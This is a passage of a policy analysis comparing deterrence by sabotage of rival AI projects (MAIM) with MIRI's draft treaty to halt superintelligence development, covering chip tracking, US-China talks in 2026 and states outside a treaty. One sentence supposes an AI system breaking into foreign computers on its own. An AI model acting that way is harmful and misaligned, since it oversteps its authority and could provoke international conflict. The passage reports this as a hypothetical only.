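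Rivals might also have too little time to act. The paper's main example of a dangerous project is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation builds a better one. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put the time from there to superintelligence at months to years, enough for rivals to intervene. Abecassis thinks it could take days or weeks. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so both figures are guesses. If the shorter one is right, a government would have to decide whether to attack almost as soon as its spies reported the project.

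### Where is the line?

A recursion would probably develop gradually. Engineers already use AI to write code and analyse experiments, and a company could give it a little more of the work each month. Critics compare this to slicing a salami, because no single slice would seem to justify a war. If AI did 80 percent of a laboratory's research in March and 85 percent in April, a rival would find it hard to explain why it attacked in April.

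Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by shutting down the power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would get a jet shot down, but it is probably more cautious than it would be if it knew nothing would happen.

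These examples are only partly comparable. When a power grid fails or a jet crosses a border, everyone knows that something has happened, but not what the response will be. In a recursion, the rival might not know whether the event had taken place. Vague threats also make it harder to reassure a government that stays within the limits. For example, a company that stopped at 80 percent automation could not be sure that this was low enough.

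The MIRI essay recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Outsiders can observe both more easily than they can judge a model. But governments would then be threatening each other over the chips and data centers that ordinary AI services depend on, and would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections might allow lines earlier than a recursion. Their position would then be similar to the MIRI essay's, since both would have governments enforce limits that inspectors could check.

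### Would sabotage stop the project?

The MIRI essay argues that sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can usually return to an earlier copy if someone spoils a run. Software that damages equipment would probably reach only some of the chips before engineers noticed and cut the power. It would also be difficult to destroy enough sites with missiles. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, both sides kept sabotaging each other and neither stopped developing AI, though he admits the sample is limited.

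His best evidence comes from Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and was discovered in 2010. American and Israeli intelligence services are widely thought to have created it. According to the essay, it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the damaged machines and later expanded the plant. If a similar attack disabled 11 percent of the chips at the site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the other chips took over the work, matching Grok 4's training run would take 65 days instead of 58.

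Bombing does more damage, but governments can recover from it too. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had started operating. Iraq lost one possible source of plutonium, then began a larger secret programme based on enriching uranium. Inspectors learned its full extent only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi nuclear weapon or made Saddam Hussein more determined to build one. Iraq still had no such weapon ten years after the raid, but the war and inspections had much to do with its failure to build one later.

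In June 2025, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and killed more than ten nuclear scientists. American bombers then struck the main enrichment plants, which were badly damaged. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The attacks also left inspectors knowing less about Iran's most dangerous material. Iran suspended its co-operation with the IAEA, and in November the agency still could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which could yield several bombs after further enrichment.

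These cases suggest that an attack can delay a program, and that the victim may use the delay to hide it. But chips are harder to replace than centrifuges. Iran could make its own centrifuges, whereas most countries depend on a few foreign factories for advanced chips. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that great powers could block this supply for months or years. Hardening data centers against attack would also take time and money that a developer could have spent on AI.

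An attacker would face the opposite problem against the United States, because American companies have so many chips. Five of them own about 10.7 million H100-equivalents. If a superintelligence took a hundred times as much computation as Grok 4, a project would need about 1.6 million H100-equivalents to finish within a year. To rule this out by attacking chips alone, China would have to disable roughly 85 percent of the five companies' chips, some of which are outside the United States. It might do better to strike the power supply or the project's site early, but the companies could try again elsewhere.

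### Would anyone believe the threat?

Even a state capable of sabotage may be afraid to attempt it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Delaney adds that China seems to have no long-range missile that the United States could be sure was not carrying a nuclear warhead, so American commanders might have to decide how to respond before it landed. He also notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without doing much afterwards.

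Hendrycks and Khoja expect the ladder to solve part of this problem. A state that begins with minor sabotage shows that it is serious without starting a war. They also think attitudes will change, as they did toward mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes may change, but they would have to do so before the dangerous project was finished.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a different doubt, raised by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the American research organisation RAND. A government threatened with sabotage loses its AI project if it gives in, and also if it ignores the threat and is attacked. It may therefore decide that it has little to lose by carrying on.

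Suppose success would be worth 100 times the project's cost, and the saboteurs would destroy only the project. A government that cared only about the average result would go ahead if its chance of success was above 1 percent. If the saboteurs would also cause other damage worth 50 times the cost whenever they stopped the project, the government would need a chance above 34 percent. To deter such a government, saboteurs must therefore be almost certain to stop the project, or they must threaten a further punishment. The MIRI essay makes the same point without numbers and warns that threats of punishment are more likely to lead to war. Real governments are often more cautious than this calculation assumes, which strengthens the case for MAIM.

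In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a government that refused to stop. The government would have to spend money on protecting its project, and might avoid the riskiest methods if these were the most likely to provoke an attack. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. This is a more modest claim than saying the threat would deter the government, because a rival that is only delayed can still build a superintelligence.

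### Deterrence inside a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because they think governments would break it unless someone threatened force. MIRI's drafters have a similar worry, and Article XII of both their drafts would let members sabotage or bomb a prohibited project. Hendrycks and Khoja call inspections and agreed escalation ladders "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements". They disagree with MIRI less about whether to use force than about what force should prevent and whether governments should first agree to stop.

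Consolidating chips would make both inspection and sabotage easier, because there would be fewer sites. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader defending MAIM suggested that states might agree to consolidate their chips so that each could still disable the other's projects even as training came to need less hardware. The drafts are less consistent than Hendrycks and colleagues, because they rely on the threat of force but would let data centers stay near cities.

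The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would combine the two ideas more closely. It builds on older plans for central international control of AI development and proposes an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The organisation and every participating nation would each have significant deterrence capabilities. This could answer the objection that an international owner of chips would be too powerful for anyone to stop. It would also protect smaller members better than a council on which only the United States and China had a vote.

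But spreading the power to sabotage makes mistakes more likely. If each of two countries had a 2 percent chance each year of attacking by mistake, there would be a 4 percent chance that at least one did. With ten countries, the chance would be 18 percent. An organisation with trusted inspectors might lower the risk for each country, perhaps by enough to make up for the larger number of countries. For ten countries to be as safe as two, the yearly chance for each would have to fall to about 0.4 percent.

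Some researchers at RAND would instead make AI systems harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes discouraging attacks by making the AI industry more resilient, without slowing its progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilient data centers would give a government less reason to fear a surprise attack but would also make an illegal project harder to stop, so this approach fits badly with both MAIM and MIRI's drafts.

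### Which route is safer?

Governments could begin deterrence much sooner than they could put a treaty into effect. They already have spies and military hackers and need no one's agreement to use them, while a treaty needs political will and instruments that experts think may take years to develop. The MIRI essay asks why, if the incentives are so strong, nobody has openly threatened or sabotaged AI projects beyond imposing export controls. Governments may not yet think their rivals are close enough to superintelligence, or they may never see the danger clearly enough to act.

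Deterrence would probably also become less stable over time. Companies may learn to train models across scattered sites, improve their security or build fortified data centers. Each step could make a rival want to attack before an attack would no longer work. Better training methods would weaken a treaty as well, but its members could tighten the limits together. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a verifiable arrangement.

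Suppose American intelligence wrongly concludes that a new Chinese data center is running a recursion. Without a treaty, the United States could ask for an explanation, but it would have no agreed way to check the answer and might turn to sabotage. Under the September 2025 draft, it could ask the council for an inspection. Under the November draft, China could veto that inspection. The two countries would then be in much the same position as under MAIM, except that routine monitoring would have made the mistake less likely.

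The routes differ most in the AI development they allow. Under MAIM, companies could train models far larger than MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, as long as no rival saw the training as a bid for dominance or a serious risk of losing control. People would keep more of the benefits of new AI, and governments would not need to police ordinary research. But if China and the United States advanced at the same pace, neither might ever have a strong enough reason to attack, and they could reach superintelligence together. Delaney thinks a slow, joint advance would give researchers more time to solve alignment. MIRI's drafters would still regard reaching superintelligence as a disaster if researchers had not solved alignment by then.

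## Have governments moved toward such a treaty?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not announced any limits on training models, any disclosure of where their chips were, or any inspections of each other's data centers. A treaty to consolidate chips would need all three.

MIRI's drafters did not expect quick progress. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. They think leaders would act if they understood the danger, and they sketch a path of six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

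1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that rules out certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals and elections. Both countries start to track chips and declare some of the results.
2. Senior officials set up secure communication channels. The two governments confidentially tell each other every year about their most important AI systems, including the location and capacity of the data centers, and give notice of very large training runs.
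3. They negotiate the training ban and the consolidation of chips, and test inspection methods on each other.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the halt to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, after weeks of calls by prominent figures in technology and politics for stricter rules on AI. Both governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the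 term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole field, so the American name does not mean that the talks are about ASI in MIRI's sense.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a more general account, reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*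 (2026).

The incident channel belongs to the second of MIRI's stages, and the understanding on military decisions resembles part of the first. The channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI system broke into Chinese computers and Washington needed to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But each government would choose what to report, and the other could not check it. Neither has promised to declare its chips or its large training runs.

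On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also rejected international limits. In a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders, he called the technology "almost completely good" and said the United States would oppose "anything to control or stifle SI", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. A ban on large training runs would clearly be such a control. He and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that they were still far apart on AI chips and export controls.

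### Tracking chips that go abroad

American lawmakers have done more about chips than diplomats have. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other measures on China in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. But the measures were still not law, and the Trump administration had not endorsed them as of mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

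The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require some security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose "periodic on-site audits" instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who can predict an audit can move the evidence beforehand. The objection is sensible, and it is why MIRI's draft would let inspectors demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours.

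The industry disputed whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to install software that can show American auditors where the chips are. The announcement is good evidence that tracking works when the customer cooperates, but it does not show that the software would work against a government trying to hide chips.

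The act would also miss most of the world's chips, because it covers only those that go abroad. About three quarters of advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation. The information would go only to the American government.

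The other two measures would restrict China more directly. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting already requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. The rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from using chips in those countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

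The table compares these steps with what consolidation would require.

| Step | Agreement with China | Shared data on chip locations | Limit on training | Foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | Yes, to talk and report incidents | No | No | No |
| Understanding on military decisions, November | Yes, in separate accounts | No | No | No |
| Commerce Department rule, November | No, China objects | No | Indirectly, for Chinese companies abroad | No |
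| Nvidia's tracking software, November | No | With American auditors only | No | No |
| Chip Security Act, not yet law | No | With the American government only | No | Perhaps audits of sites abroad |

Some of this would still help a future treaty. Scher and colleagues advise governments to start tracking chips now and to keep advanced chipmaking in a small group of countries. American officials who had spent several years tracking exports would know far more about where to look for chips. But the same measures antagonise China, whose consent the treaty needs most, and give it a stronger reason to build its own supply chain.

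### The case for a democratic lead

Many American politicians would object to MIRI's treaty simply because it gives up the country's lead, as its drafters admit. In the Carnegie paper, Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a careful case for the opposite policy. They want democracies to build computing capacity ahead of their authoritarian rivals, because countries that host data centers can tax and regulate them and influence which safety tests developers must run.

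They also argue that a comfortable democratic lead would be safer. A close race tempts everyone to cut corners, while a lead would give democracies time for proper oversight. Authoritarian governments are more likely to silence critics and hide failures, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl, so a race they led would carry a higher risk of catastrophe. The paper calls for "a shift in relative progress" towards democracies, rather than faster building worldwide, through faster permits, better grid connections, shared supply chains and joint research on safety.

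Its main finding is that the speed of starting operations matters more than electricity prices or taxes. A typical large data center takes about 24 months to start operating in the United States and 42 in Germany. A year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million over its life, or roughly 5.5 percent of its value.

How much a lead over China would improve safety depends on how much time developers need. In 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China had 14 percent, according to the paper. Yet a MIRI estimate that year put the nearest Chinese company only about six months behind. A lead of that size could be valuable if developers need a few extra months of testing, but even a much larger one would run out if alignment takes decades. A lead over China also wouldn't stop American companies from cutting corners to beat each other.

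The deeper disagreement is about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Which country builds one matters enormously if somebody can control it, but little if nobody can. If control is possible, a treaty that gave up the democracies' lead could be a serious mistake. Phillips-Robins and colleagues do not claim that this lead would last forever, since they accept that democracies cannot indefinitely prevent authoritarian states from developing powerful AI.

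American policy is closer to the Carnegie paper's position than to MIRI's. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, not including China, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. The partners included Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, but also Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies.

### Lost benefits and new state powers

A halt would cost investors a great deal of money. The largest American technology companies planned to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2 percent of the country's economic output, and much of that spending depends on the hope of better models. In the Carnegie paper's financial model, a 5 percent rise in revenue increases a data center's value by 8.5 percent. If a fall in revenue worked the same way, a typical 100-megawatt site that lost a fifth of its income because it could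 offer only old models would lose about a third of its value, or $3.4 billion.

The treaty would still let people use today's models and new specialised ones. This partly answers the objection, because many useful applications of existing models have yet to be developed. It would not persuade someone who expects cures for diseases to come from much more capable models, and the drafters do not deny that a halt could delay such cures.

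Others fear the powers governments would gain. Officials would keep registers of chips, monitor data centers and track researchers, and an authoritarian government could use the same records against its critics. Scher and colleagues answer that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. The powers are therefore not new, but extending them to AI may still be unsafe.

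Their better reply is that continued AI development also threatens freedom. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that AI makes it cheaper to monitor and suppress dissent. A halt would keep these tools from improving much, but governments could keep using the ones they have. The treaty's threat to freedom would therefore depend largely on domestic courts and legislatures, which the draft leaves to each country.

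### States that stay outside

Critics also ask why any country would stop if others could carry on. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that a single reckless project outside the treaty could defeat its purpose. Non-members could also cause smaller problems by hiring researchers who had lost their jobs, hosting secret work for member states, or selling AI services more cheaply because they had no inspectors to satisfy.

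The team still thinks a coalition that controlled chips, chip factories and cloud computing could make the treaty work without every country joining. Inspectors would stop outsiders from renting members' chips for forbidden work, and members would ban imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing, and richer members would help pay for monitoring. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest, while those who stayed could get paid positions in safer research.

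This is convincing for a country with few chips and no way to make them. The team's strongest claim is that an outside country would find it "virtually impossible" to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. That claim assumes that China has joined, along with the United States and its close allies.

If China stayed out, its small share of the chip market would give other countries little protection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's output of AI chips was between 1 and 4 percent of American output in 2025, and expect 1 to 2 percent in 2026. If American companies produced 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, 1 percent of that would be 100,000, enough to match Grok 4's training run in 58 days. China also already has a large stock of chips. If its 14 percent share of computing clusters also held for the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2026,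 it had about two million.

China's share of chip production can also fall while its output grows. If Chinese output rose by half while American output doubled, China's share would drop from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. The Chinese government has put more than $150 billion into the industry since 2014, and the country generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, so it could power any chips it managed to make.

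Supporters of the Match Act hope to slow this growth by cutting off equipment (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). That might limit the number of unmonitored chips, but it could not reduce it to zero. A coalition without China could therefore delay a Chinese superintelligence, but could not prevent one without force.

Chinese chip production would matter even if China joined the treaty, because a member with its own factories could leave without losing its supply of chips. If China's chip industry keeps growing, a treaty signed in 2035 would give the other members less leverage over China than one signed now.
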